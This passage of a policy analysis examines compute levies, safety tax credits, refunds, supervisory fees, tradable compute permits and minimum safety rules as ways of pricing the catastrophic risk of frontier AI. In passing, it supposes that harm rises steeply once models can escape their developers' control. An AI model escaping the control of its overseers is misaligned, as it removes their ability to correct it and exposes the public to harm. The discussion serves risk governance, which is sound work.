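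Hospitals, banks and governments may learn to defend themselves against an old ability, which would reduce the expected harm and support a lower charge. But many more people, some of them malicious, can afford to reproduce an ability when it costs $580,000 instead of $140 million. For the most destructive abilities, this wider access seems the greater concern, so lowering the charge is hard to justify without evidence that defences have improved.

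### Indexing, reopening and moving thresholds

The simplest fix is to raise the rate each year in proportion to the estimated gain in efficiency. If compute requirements fall by two-thirds each year, the rate triples each year, from $10 to $30 and then $90. Announcing the formula in advance also lets developers plan, which is the main benefit of fixed terms in a periodic price review.

The formula has to be updated with new measurements of progress. Suppose the government assumes that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months when it really halves every five. After one year the charge on that ability is 54% of what it should be, and after five years it is 4%. If the compute needed really halves every 14 months, the charge is 56% too high after one year and about nine times what it should be after five. A yearly correction keeps the error small compared with the uncertainty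 about harm.

A regulator could measure progress by keeping a fixed set of tests and recording the least compute used by any known model that passes them. If that figure fell from 10^26 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, the rate would rise by a factor of 2.5. Developers would have a reason to hide their most efficient methods, since publishing them would raise everyone's levy, but competition already gives them a much stronger one.

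Indexing goes wrong if the government applies it mechanically to ever larger models. After five years of tripling, the rate would be $2,430 per 10^20 FLOP, and a developer would owe $243 billion for a run of 10^28 FLOP. That charge is correct only if the run has a 24% chance of causing the trillion-dollar loss. The original risk estimate was about 1 in 100,000, and multiplying it by 24,300 does not establish the larger model's risk. The government would need a new estimate for models far beyond those it had studied.

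It could instead keep the rate fixed and reopen the decision early whenever algorithmic efficiency doubled. On the estimates above, this would happen every 5 to 14 months, or 4 to 12 times in five years. Ofgem needed about a year to settle its latest price controls, and a levy review of that length would often still be running when the next one became due. Early reopening makes more sense for events that a formula can't handle, such as a serious accident or a discovery that makes models much easier to control. A workable arrangement would be to update the efficiency index every year, review the estimate of harm every two years or so, and reopen the terms in between only for such events.

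Many proposals also exempt smaller models, which requires a threshold. California and New York use 10^26 FLOP to decide which models their safety laws cover, and the European Union presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. A fixed threshold covers more models as developers use more compute, but models below it also gain increasingly dangerous abilities as algorithms improve.

Tying the threshold to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the largest known run, exempts small companies and needs no estimate of efficiency. But it can quickly exempt dangerous models too. Suppose the model that prompted the levy took 10^27 FLOP, the largest run at the time, and the largest runs grow fourfold a year. After two years the largest run is 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP and the threshold is 1.6 × 10^27. Meanwhile, the compute needed to match the original model has fallen by a factor of nine, to 1.1 × 10^26, so a developer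 could train an equally capable model without paying the levy.

A threshold that tracks a fixed level of capability would instead have to fall from 10^26 to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in five years. At the prices used above, a training run of that size costs $580,000, so the levy would cover university laboratories and many ordinary companies.

A threshold tied to the frontier therefore suits a levy meant to slow a race between the leading developers. A levy on dangerous abilities needs a falling threshold at first, and after a few years it would probably have to be based on a model's test results instead of how much compute went into it. The European Commission can already change its threshold without new legislation, and Californian officials must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year.

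### Taxing a productive input

Economists mainly object to a compute tax because compute is an input to other production. Korinek and Lockwood compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, compares it to taxing ladders to protect people who climb trees with their bare hands. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that taxing chips, power and data centres raises costs before anyone has produced a final good. Korinek is an unpaid member of an advisory council of Anthropic, which would owe the tax, but the company had no say in his and Lockwood's analysis.

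The argument rests on a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. Suppose a company can do a job with $100 of compute or $110 of labour. A 20% tax on compute raises its cost to $120, so the company switches to labour. Society spends an extra $10 on the job, and the government collects nothing. A tax on what consumers buy would have raised money without pushing the company towards the more expensive method.

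That is a strong case against taxing compute to raise revenue, but it doesn't settle whether to charge for the harm compute does. If the $100 of compute also does $15 of expected harm to outsiders, its total cost is $115, and labour at $110 is cheaper. A $15 levy would then lead the company to choose labour, as it should. But if the harm is only $1, the same levy pushes the company into the more expensive method, which is the damage the critics describe.

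Critics also compare the levy with a neutral tax system, which the United States doesn't have. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* (2026) argues that the tax code subsidises corporate borrowing for AI data centres. Korinek and Lockwood themselves note that the effective tax on a debt-financed investment can be negative when companies can deduct both interest and rapid depreciation. According to Ramzanali, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, though not all of it was for AI. A government worried about too much compute could start by ending such subsidies, without having to estimate catastrophic risk.

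A high levy would still have an economic cost. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, Ostertag (2026) expects such a tax to slow productivity growth, and the economist Pascual Restrepo asked in the Journal's report why anyone would raise the cost of discovering drugs, forecasting the weather and detecting fraud. A levy on training by a few frontier developers would affect these uses less than a tax on all compute, but it would delay better models that might improve them.

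Some critics would rather tax unusually high profits. Korinek and Lockwood see this as an efficient way to raise money from chip makers with a monopoly, because it takes profits that the companies didn't need in order to invest. But such a tax would do little for safety, because it wouldn't change what the companies do.

### Relocation, split runs and distillation

A training run can take place far from the developer's customers. With a levy of 7%, a developer saves money by moving the run to any country where compute costs less than 7% more. The country charging the levy loses the revenue and the data centre, and its people remain just as exposed to a catastrophe. Faivre and Cen note that coordination between countries would reduce this problem and that taxes on consumption are harder to escape by moving.

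A government could combine the two approaches by charging for training compute at the point of sale. Any developer that sold a model in the country would owe a share of the levy on the FLOP used to train it, equal to the country's share of the model's sales, wherever the training took place. If the country made up 30% of sales of a 10^26 FLOP model, the developer would owe it $3 million of the $10 million. The developer could avoid the levy only by not selling there. This would work best for a large market, since a small one might lose access to the model. The levy could also provoke retaliation. Irwin and colleagues recall that the United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed digital services, and suggest that countries act in groups.

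Having cloud providers collect the levy works for developers that rent their compute. Irwin and colleagues point out that these providers already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training or for running a model. They have fewer chances to understate usage than developers do, and the government would deal with only a few large collectors. But Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, so the collector and the taxpayer would be the same company. Inspectors would have to compare its records with its electricity bills and chip purchases, because it is much harder to falsify all three consistently.

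Splitting a training run into pieces reduces the levy only if there is a threshold. If the levy applies from the first FLOP, a developer owes the same for two runs of 5 × 10^25 as for one of 10^26. If it covers only the compute above 10^26, the developer owes $10 million for a run of 2 × 10^26 but nothing for two runs of 10^26. A developer could therefore train a model to the limit, stop, and call the rest of the training a new project. California's safety law deals with this by counting later fine-tuning towards the original model's training compute. A levy could go further and give each group of companies a single yearly allowance for all its training, so that dividing the work between models or subsidiaries would not save money.

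Distillation is harder to deal with. It means training a small model on the answers of a larger one, which gives it much of the larger model's ability with far less compute. A developer would owe only $100,000 on a copy that needs 10^24 FLOP. If the same developer has already paid $10 million on the large model, this may be acceptable, though the copy can spread the danger further. If the large model belongs to a rival or comes from a country without a levy, the copy's developer avoids nearly the whole charge. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the copy cost more than $5 million. At the prices used here, the compute for a copy of 10^24 FLOP would cost $1.4 million, so that rule would not cover it. A levy on the copy could also count part of the original model's compute, but the tax authority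 would have to prove where the training answers came from.

A levy collected by cloud providers or through sales taxes can't cover models that people download and run on their own machines. Irwin and colleagues propose research into an international register of advanced chips and into hardware that can verify how its owner uses it. Until such a system exists, a levy would give users another reason to choose downloaded models. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, and developers can't withdraw them after discovering a danger.

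## Where levy money could go

A levy affects developers when they pay it and again when the government spends the money. Suppose three developers use 50, 30 and 20 units of compute, and a levy of $0.2 million per unit raises $20 million. If the treasury keeps the money, the developers have $20 million less for everything, including safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that taking resources from a few racing developers can make the race less safe. If the government returns the money to the developers, compute still costs more but the developers as a group are no poorer. The government could also spend the money on safety research or inspectors.

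### Sweden's refunded charge

Since 1992 Sweden has charged power stations and other large combustion plants for the nitrogen oxides they emit. The OECD's *The Swedish Tax on Nitrogen Oxide Emissions* explains that the government refunds the money to the same plants in proportion to the energy they generate. The rate rose in 2008 to 50 kronor (about $5) per kilogram, according to the IEA's *Nitrogen Oxides (NOx) Charge*. The Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Emissions of Nitrogen Oxides from Energy Production Act* (1990) limits the charge to units that produce at least 25 gigawatt-hours of useful energy a year.

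Suppose two plants produce the same amount of energy, but one emits 20,000 kilograms and the other 40,000. The first pays 1 million kronor and the second 2 million, and each gets back 1.5 million. The cleaner plant gains half a million kronor overall, and the dirtier one loses the same amount.

The refund weakens the incentive to cut emissions if few plants share the fund. When one of these two plants emits a kilogram less, it saves 50 kronor in charges, but the fund shrinks by 50 kronor and the plant's own refund by 25, so it gains only 25. With a hundred equal plants, it would gain 49.50. Sweden has many plants, whereas a levy on frontier AI would have five to ten payers.

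Plants that measure their emissions continuously pay for the measured amount. The others pay as if they had emitted 250 milligrams for each megajoule of fuel, which comes to 45 kronor per megawatt-hour. Any plant that emits much less than the assumed amount therefore has a good reason to install a meter. An AI regulator could similarly assume a high risk for any developer that refuses to admit evaluators.

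The charge seems to have reduced emissions. In a student thesis on 272 firms from 1992 to 2013, Larsson (2015) found that firms emitted less per unit of energy when the inflation-adjusted charge was higher, and also after the 2008 increase. Among individual sectors, the effect was statistically significant for the wood industry. All the firms faced the same rate at the same time, so better equipment or stricter permits could explain part of the result. The consultancy Anthesis has since studied ways to add investment support to the charge, because it expects climate policy to do little about nitrogen oxides in some sectors.

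### Refunds for safety spending

A government could refund a compute levy in proportion to each developer's verified safety spending. Suppose the three developers spend $10 million, $12 million and $18 million on safety:

| $ million | Levy paid | Safety spending | Refund | Net position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A (50 units) | 10 | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| Developer B (30 units) | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
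| Developer C (20 units) | 4 | 18 | 9 | +5 |

If F is the fund, *s* is one developer's safety spending and S is the total for all developers, the refund is F × *s*/S. Another dollar of safety spending raises the developer's share of the fund, but it also raises the total by which the fund is divided. The developer's refund therefore grows by

F × (S − *s*) / S²

For A this is 20 × 30 / 1,600, or 37.5 cents. B gains 35 cents and C gains 27.5 cents. The largest discount goes to the developer that spends least, which is useful if that developer still has cheap improvements to make.

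The gain exceeds a dollar when F is greater than S²/(S − *s*), which is $53.3 million for A, $57.1 million for B and $72.7 million for C. If the government tripled the levy and nobody changed their behaviour, the fund would be $60 million and A would get back $1.125 for each extra dollar it spent on safety, so it would profit even if the work was useless. The government can prevent this by capping the fund at total safety spending.

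That limit doesn't deter relabelling, because a developer that calls existing work "safety" spends nothing extra. If A relabels $1 million of product testing, its refund rises by about $366,000 and the refunds to B and C fall by the same total, which gives them a reason to relabel too. If all three double their claims this way, each receives the same refund as before and no model is any safer. The three could also agree to halve their real safety spending, which would save them $20 million in total without changing their refunds.

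The refund also reduces the levy's effect on compute, as it does in the Swedish example. C gets back 45% of what it pays into the fund, so its net levy on another unit of compute is $0.11 million instead of $0.2 million. The government would have to raise the levy to $0.36 million per unit to make C pay the intended $0.2 million.

Sweden avoids the relabelling problem by charging for the harm and refunding the money in proportion to output, so nobody has to decide which spending counts. A regulator copying this closely would charge developers for the estimated harm from their models and refund the money in proportion to revenue. Developers that did less harm than average for their revenue would gain money and the others would lose it, much as under yardstick competition. But nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe nearly as well as an instrument in a chimney can measure nitrogen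 oxides. Until estimates improve, such a scheme would suit only harms that happen often enough to be counted.

### A 25% tax credit

A tax credit pays a fixed percentage of safety spending, so developers no longer compete for shares of a fund and gain nothing by agreeing to spend less. In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a 25% credit for research on AI security and responsible development in its *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025). To qualify, developers would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish their findings with any necessary redactions, and maintain a public policy for managing the risks of more capable models. The US Treasury and the tax authority would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reports that the group tried to persuade Republicans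 to put the credit into that year's budget package.

The credit's value depends on details that can look minor. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a developer with $40 million of qualifying research, which would make $10 million of its income tax-free. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, that saves $2.1 million, whereas an ordinary 25% credit would cut the tax bill by the full $10 million. If that credit applied only to the increase in spending from the year before, and the developer had spent $36 million that year, it would receive $1 million.

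The rule about the previous year's spending could also produce odd results. If the credit covers all qualifying research, the developer that spent $36 million last year gets nothing for spending the same amount again, but $9 million for spending one dollar more. It could collect about $9 million every year by raising its spending by a dollar each time.

Limiting the credit to the increase would stop this but reward swings in spending. A developer that alternated between $20 million and $60 million would earn $10 million every second year, while one that spent a steady $40 million would earn nothing. A developer that permanently raised its spending would get the credit once. Measuring the increase against an average of several earlier years would reduce these problems, but higher spending now would still raise the baseline later, which is the ratchet effect again.

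A developer that makes no profit owes no tax for the credit to reduce. Haykel suggests paying such developers in cash or letting them sell the credit to other companies. Otherwise, the credit would favour large, profitable companies such as Google over OpenAI and Anthropic.

A 25% credit would mostly support work that a developer already finds nearly worthwhile. The $30 million project described earlier would spare each of five developers $10 million in losses. A credit on its whole cost would lower that cost to $22.5 million, which is still more than any one developer would gain. A developer would do the project alone only if the credit exceeded two-thirds of the cost. Requiring publication helps the other four developers benefit, but it doesn't give the developer paying for the project any more reason to start.

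### The case for rewards over penalties

*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, a draft by the law professors Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel, proposed a broader package that combined a credit for safety research with tax credits for customers who buy safe AI, rising tax penalties for developers that break safety standards, and public research paid for by those penalties. Narotzki, who reviewed the draft, explains that the government could also take back tax benefits if a developer's system later failed badly. The published version, *Racing to Safety* (2026), by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, says that laboratories invest tens to hundreds of times more in making AI powerful than in making it safe. It argues that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

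Arbel (2026) makes the political case for rewards in *Catalytic Regulation*. American policymakers fear losing a race with China and don't want to restrict their own companies, but they may accept a tax break. Rewards could also produce the tests and methods a later law would need, and strengthen the position of employees who already care about safety.

Arbel's main precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for research into rare diseases. The companies already had plenty of money, but in Arbel's view the credit changed how they spent each additional dollar, and hundreds of new drugs followed. He sees a similar problem in AI, where OpenAI pledged 20% of its existing compute to a safety team and then, he says, gave it 1% to 2%.

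The precedent is weaker than it looks. The same Act also gave companies seven years of exclusive rights to sell an orphan drug, so the credit wasn't solely responsible for the Act's success. A rare disease is also easier to define than safety research, and regulators check that a drug works before approving it. Narotzki notes that AI safety has no comparable endpoint, though Eyal and Arbel would start with broad categories of spending and refine them rather than wait for perfect measures.

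Arbel's customer credit would reach foreign developers, because anyone selling to Americans could apply for a safety certificate. His example is a 10% credit on each token from a certified model. But cheaper tokens would encourage people to use more of them. If certified models are 5% safer per use and people use them 10% more, total expected harm rises by 4.5%. A credit financed by a charge on uncertified models would avoid some of this increase.

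He also recommends prizes and public rankings, which cost little. He cites as evidence an American workplace scheme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. Much of that gap may exist because safer workplaces are more likely to apply.

Whether the measures have "little downside", as Arbel says, depends on how developers respond. If a credit covers work that a developer had already planned, the developer can spend the extra money on capability research. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a somewhat safer developer can often reduce safety. In Gan's model of a race, more safety spending achieves much less when nothing limits the developers' speed, and a credit doesn't limit their speed if it leaves capability research as profitable as before.

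### What research credits actually buy

Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept eight kinds of research, including AI alignment, data privacy and human-AI collaboration. The last covers research on how people can work effectively with AI, which could include much ordinary product design. Arbel admits that it is hard to tell safety work from capability work, and reports that scores on many safety benchmarks rise when models simply become more capable. But he argues that developers already have ample reason to fund capability research and would be irrational to devise elaborate schemes to divert modest subsidies to it.

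But relabelling can be simple. If a developer could pass off $100 million of product-reliability work as "robustness" research, a 25% credit would be worth $25 million.

Studies suggest that ordinary research credits raise reported research. A 2000 review by Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen concluded that a dollar of credit leads to about a dollar of extra research. But some reported research may be other spending under a new label. Zhao Chen and colleagues (2021) studied a Chinese scheme that cut taxes for companies whose research spending passed a threshold, and estimated that relabelling accounted for about a quarter of the research those companies reported. The American proposal has a similar threshold, since a developer must spend more than it did the previous year.

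Credits can also push up pay. Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that American government spending on research raised the salaries of scientists and engineers, because their number grows slowly. He calculated that estimates that ignore this could overstate how much the spending increases research by 30% to 50%. Experienced AI safety researchers are also scarce. The ordinary American research credit has no cap on salaries, so a multimillion-dollar salary can qualify, according to Bloomberg Government's *Can Soaring Tech Salaries Still Qualify for R&D Tax Credits?* A safety credit without a cap could largely pay developers to hire researchers away from one another, or from universities and public institutes.

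The ordinary research credit could also reduce the effect of a safety credit. Roberson, Donatello and DeSantis explain in *Research Credit Audits* that the ordinary credit is generally 20% under the traditional method, which counts only spending above a base amount. An extra dollar of capability research can therefore cost a developer as little as 80 cents. If a developer could claim only one credit, a 25% safety credit would bring the cost of an extra dollar of safety research to 75 cents, 5 cents less than capability research. If it could claim both, safety research would cost 55 cents, a large enough difference to matter.

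The ordinary R&D credit could cancel most of a compute levy. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* reports that the credit covers some computing that companies rent for research, and that OpenAI wants the government to modernise the rule. If a 25% levy raised the cost of $100 of rented compute to $125, a 20% credit on the original price would bring it down to $105. A government that wanted the levy to slow capability research would have to exclude that compute from the credit.

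### A common fund for safety research

Levy money could instead pay for safety research that every developer can use. This solves the free-rider problem more directly than a credit does, because every developer that owes the levy helps pay for the research. The government also chooses the projects itself, so it doesn't have to search a company's accounts for safety spending.

Choosing which projects to fund is then the difficult part. Developers know best which problems their newest models have, but they would favour research that also improves their products. Outside researchers are more independent but may be unable to study those models properly. A panel with a majority of independent members could choose the projects, and regulators could require developers to give outside researchers access to their models as a condition of selling them.

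Eyal and Arbel would pay for public research out of penalties. That income would be unpredictable, and it would stop if developers obeyed the rules. A compute levy provides steadier income, but that income also falls if the levy reduces compute use. Researchers need to know that they will still have jobs in three years. The fund could therefore hold a reserve and spend a fixed fraction of it each year, so that a drop in levy income would not immediately end projects.

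### Europe's supervisory fee

A much smaller levy could pay for inspectors. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the European Commission supervises services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission, it must charge them enough in total to cover what it expects to spend on this supervision. Each provider's fee depends on its number of users, up to a limit of 0.05% of its worldwide net income.

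The Commission charged €58.2 million in 2024 to pay for its work in 2025, as Kroet (2025) reported. It spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned, and will take the surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. In 2025 it charged €54.8 million, and every provider paid on time, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

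The companies paid on time but still sued. Meta and TikTok both challenged their 2023 fees, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. Meta expected a bill of €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). The Commission had put its method for counting users in the annulled decisions, but the law required a separate legal act for it. The judges found no error in the duty to pay, and kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after their judgments became final to give the Commission time to correct the procedure (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025)). The Commission has appealed, according to MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026). By the end of March 2026, eleven court cases over the fee were under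 way, including some brought by Google and Amazon.

A compute levy would invite similar lawsuits, since the method for counting FLOP is even easier to dispute than the method for counting users. Legislators could prevent some of these lawsuits by putting the method, or a clear power to set it, in the law from the start.

The fee is limited to 0.05% of net income, so AI developers that make a loss could owe nothing. Meta and TikTok complained that the fee burdened profitable companies while exempting loss-making rivals with many users, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, according to Dayanc's (2026) *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*. This should make OpenAI liable for the fee, but it would probably pay nothing until it made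 a profit. A limit based on revenue would make loss-making companies pay too.

The European Commission has no plans to charge a supervisory fee under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*. New York may charge AI developers such a fee. The RAISE Act's oversight office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which already bills banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them.

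A supervisory fee is too small to change how much compute developers buy, but it can pay for good inspectors, who can make other incentives work better. In the earlier example of a harmful safety cut, if extra inspectors raised the chance of detection from a quarter to a half, the penalty needed to deter the cut would fall from £12 million to £6 million.

Hiring those inspectors could cost more than the European figures suggest, because AI developers pay some researchers millions. The Commission spent about €153,000 on each full-time post, including overheads, and two-thirds of the posts were for contract staff.

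### Depending on the regulated firms

A regulator that depends on fees may hesitate to upset the companies that pay them, especially when only a few companies do. In the three-developer example, A pays half the levy, so a regulator funded by the levy would lose half its income if A moved its training abroad or went bankrupt.

American banking shows the risk of funding a regulator through fees from the firms it supervises. The Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from savings banks, some of which could move to another regulator by changing their legal form. Washington Mutual alone provided more than a tenth of its income. Examiners repeatedly found serious weaknesses in the bank's lending, but the office seldom forced it to correct them. The bank collapsed in 2008, and Congress voted to abolish the office two years later. The fees may not have been the main cause of the office's leniency,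 because it also believed in light regulation, but they gave it little reason to become stricter.

Companies can also attach conditions to their money. American drug companies agreed in 1992 to pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration, which in return accepted deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although agency staff disputed the analysis. An AI regulator that promised fast decisions in exchange for its budget might be tempted to approve a model before it had finished testing it.

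Funding a regulator directly from a compute levy would also make its income depend on the activity it may need to stop. If developers paused training for six months, the regulator could lose half a year's revenue just when it had the most to investigate.

Paying the regulator from general taxation would remove these conflicts, but politicians could then cut its budget, perhaps after lobbying by developers. It would be better for the legislature to set the budget for several years and the tax authority to collect the levy. The regulator would receive the same amount however much the levy raised, and a reserve would cover any shortfall. Developers would still pay for their supervision, but they couldn't bargain over the sum with the people who inspect them.

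## Permits, minimum safety requirements and risk ceilings

A levy sets the price of compute and lets developers decide how much to use. A government could instead set the quantity, by capping compute, requiring a minimum amount of safety work or limiting the risk that a developer may create.

### Fixing a price or a quantity

If a regulator knew exactly what it would cost developers to cut back, either a levy or a cap could achieve the same result. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which does less damage when the regulator misjudges that cost.

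Suppose a regulator wants developers to train less. It expects the best cut to be 10 units of 10^26 FLOP each, because giving up the tenth unit would cost developers $10 million and spare outsiders $10 million of harm. Each further unit costs developers $1 million more to give up than the one before. The regulator can order a cut of 10 units or charge a levy of $10 million per unit.

It then turns out that every unit costs $4 million more to give up than expected. Under the order, developers still cut 10 units. Under the levy they cut only 6, because beyond that they would rather pay. The best cut is now somewhere between 6 and 10, depending on how quickly harm rises as developers train more:

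| Rise in harm per unit, for each extra unit of training | Best cut | Loss from ordering a cut of 10 | Loss from the levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 million | 6.8 units | $6.4 million | $0.4 million |
| $1 million | 8 units | $4 million | $4 million |
| $4 million | 9.2 units | $1.6 million | $25.6 million |

Weitzman's criterion compares two slopes. Let *c* be the rate at which the cost of cutting another unit rises, *b* the rate at which the harm from another unit rises, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about costs. If both relationships are straight lines, the levy's average advantage over the order is

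σ² × (*c* − *b*) / (2*c*²)

The levy is better when costs rise faster than harm, and the fixed quantity is better when harm rises faster than costs.

Uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula. If harm turns out to be ten times greater than expected, a levy and a cap are equally wrong, because developers respond only to their own costs. The exception is when errors about harm are correlated with errors about developers' costs. For example, a breakthrough could make training both more profitable and more dangerous. Developers would then pay the levy and train more just when they should train less, which favours a cap.

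As developers use more compute, catastrophic harm may rise gently at first and then very steeply, for example once models can escape their developers' control. Far below the point where harm starts to rise steeply, a levy is the better instrument. Close to that point a cap is safer, because a regulator that slightly underestimates what developers will pay could set a levy too low to keep compute below it. But the regulator has to know roughly where the point is, and better algorithms keep moving it to lower amounts of compute. Economists often suggest softening a cap by selling unlimited extra permits at a high fixed price. This protects companies if the cap turns out to be unexpectedly expensive, but it would also let developers buy enough permits to pass the dangerous point.

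### Tradable compute permits

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, World Economic Forum, February 2026) proposes a cap on the compute for high-stakes training runs. The regulator would identify these runs by their compute and by signs of what the models can do. It would set the cap for each period and auction permits, which developers could trade. Inspectors would audit developers at random, and penalties would rise with repeated offences.

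The number of permits a developer needs would also depend on independent evaluations of its safeguards. Suppose two developers each want to train with 30 units of compute. If evaluators give the careful one a multiplier of 0.8 and the careless one 1.5, the first needs 24 permits and the second 45. At $50 million per permit, the careful developer spends $1.05 billion less, a much stronger reward than most of the refunds and credits under discussion.

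With multipliers, the cap no longer fixes the amount of compute. If evaluators lower every developer's multiplier from 1 to 0.5, 100 permits cover 200 units of training instead of 100. This is reasonable if the risk per unit has halved, but if developers have only learned to pass the evaluations, the scheme allows twice as much dangerous training. Christoph compares the multipliers to the risk weights in banking rules, but before the 2008 crisis those rules gave low weights to highly rated mortgage securities that later lost much of their value.

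Escalating penalties also suit factories better than frontier developers. A factory that emits too much this year will probably still be operating next year and can be fined more then. A developer might need to break the cap only once to win the race, so the first penalty has to be large enough to deter it.

Christoph's main evidence is the European carbon market, which opened in 2005. Governments issued too many permits and the price collapsed, but they later tightened the cap. The emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%, though renewable energy subsidies and weak economic growth also contributed. Christoph acknowledges that compute isn't itself a harm and that developers could split their work to stay below a threshold.

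Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, have different aims. They want AI companies to use less energy, and they want small companies and universities to be able to compete. Their permits cover only the computing that serves customers, because they fear that a cap on training would hurt research. The government would give the permits away according to the formula

permits = output × benchmark × assistance factor

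Output is the number of FLOP the company uses to serve customers, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company would need per FLOP. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the government can raise it for clean energy or lower it for past violations. A company that receives 100 permits and uses 20% less power than the benchmark has 20 left, which it can sell or save for later years. Companies that exceed their permits face heavy penalties.

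Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies use less compute under their scheme. In their model, if a permit costs as much as the computing it covers, a company cuts its use by 29% with typical values for the other parameters. But the model takes the permit price as given, so a permit has the same effect on use as a levy at that price. The model also holds each company's allocation fixed. Under the actual proposal, a company that serves more customers would receive more permits, which weakens its reason to cut back and leaves total compute without a firm limit.

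Like a token tax, the scheme would have a gap as a safety measure because it doesn't cover training. To save permits, a developer might even move chips from serving customers to training.

### Five buyers who are also rivals

The European carbon market has thousands of participants, and few of them could gain much by denying permits to a competitor. A market for frontier training permits would have about five large buyers, all competing with one another.

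Suppose five equally advanced developers compete for a $100 billion prize. If a head start is worth as much as it is in Gan's racing model, delaying the other four by a month raises one developer's chance of winning from 20% to about 21.2%, which is worth $1.2 billion. If it can cause that delay by buying eight permits it doesn't need, at $50 million each, it gains a net $800 million by hoarding them. It would also be reluctant to sell spare permits, because each sale would speed up a rival.

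Power companies may have abused a permit market in a similar way. The economists Jonathan Kolstad and Frank Wolak argued in 2003 that some Californian generators had used the market for nitrogen-oxide permits to raise electricity prices.

Hoarding wouldn't necessarily make AI more dangerous, at least at first, since nobody trains with a hoarded permit. The greater danger is that one developer uses all the permits. If each of five developers has 20 permits, the largest possible run is 2 × 10^27 FLOP. If one buys all 100, it can train a model with 10^28 FLOP, five times as much, without breaking the cap. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever factory emits it, but one large training run may be far more dangerous than five smaller ones. For the same reason, letting developers save permits for later years, which is harmless for most pollutants, could allow one of them to accumulate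 enough for a very large run.

A regulator could limit how many permits one company may hold, as California does in its carbon market, and limit the size of any single training run. Unused permits could expire after a few months or go back to the regulator for resale. But if there are five developers, a 25% limit would still allow four of them to buy every permit and shut out the fifth. A limit close to 20% would in effect give each developer a fixed quota and leave little to trade. The case for a permit market is therefore much weaker in AI than for carbon, although an auction would still raise money.

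### Minimum requirements along the supply chain

A minimum safety requirement is simpler than a permit, but its effect depends on which company has to meet it. Most AI products involve a developer that trains a general model and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for hospitals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a low minimum that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

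In their model, the regulator first announces the minimum safety requirements. The two companies, a developer and a specialist, then agree how to share the revenue. The developer brings its AI model up to some level of safety, and the specialist then decides how much more to add. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each increase in safety costs more than the last. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and raising safety by *x* costs a company *x*².

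Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each raises safety by 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5. If the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.4, safety falls to 0.4, even though the product was already safer than that. The developer can now do nothing and rely on the law to make the specialist meet the minimum. The specialist reaches 0.4 by itself and stops there, because going further would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue.

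| Minimum requirement | Safety after the developer's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by continuing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that every version of this simple model in which both companies share the revenue has some minimum that lowers safety. They also simulated nearly 50,000 cases in which companies choose performance as well as safety, and found the same effect when the minimum was slightly below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist.

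In this example, a strict minimum for the specialist alone raises safety, but the developer takes all the profit. With suitable minimums for both, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each had been doing too little because it paid the whole cost of its own safety work and received only half the revenue. They would have liked to promise each other to do more, but without a legal minimum the promise was not credible, because the specialist moves last and would have broken it.

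The gain in profit depends on customers paying for safety, which they may not do when the danger is to other people. The model also leaves out rival developers and assumes the regulator can measure safety perfectly. Still, the warning is useful for governments that would rather regulate the uses of AI than the companies that train it. A minimum safety requirement for hospitals or banks should either be well above what their suppliers already achieve or be paired with a requirement for the developer.

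### A fixed share for safety

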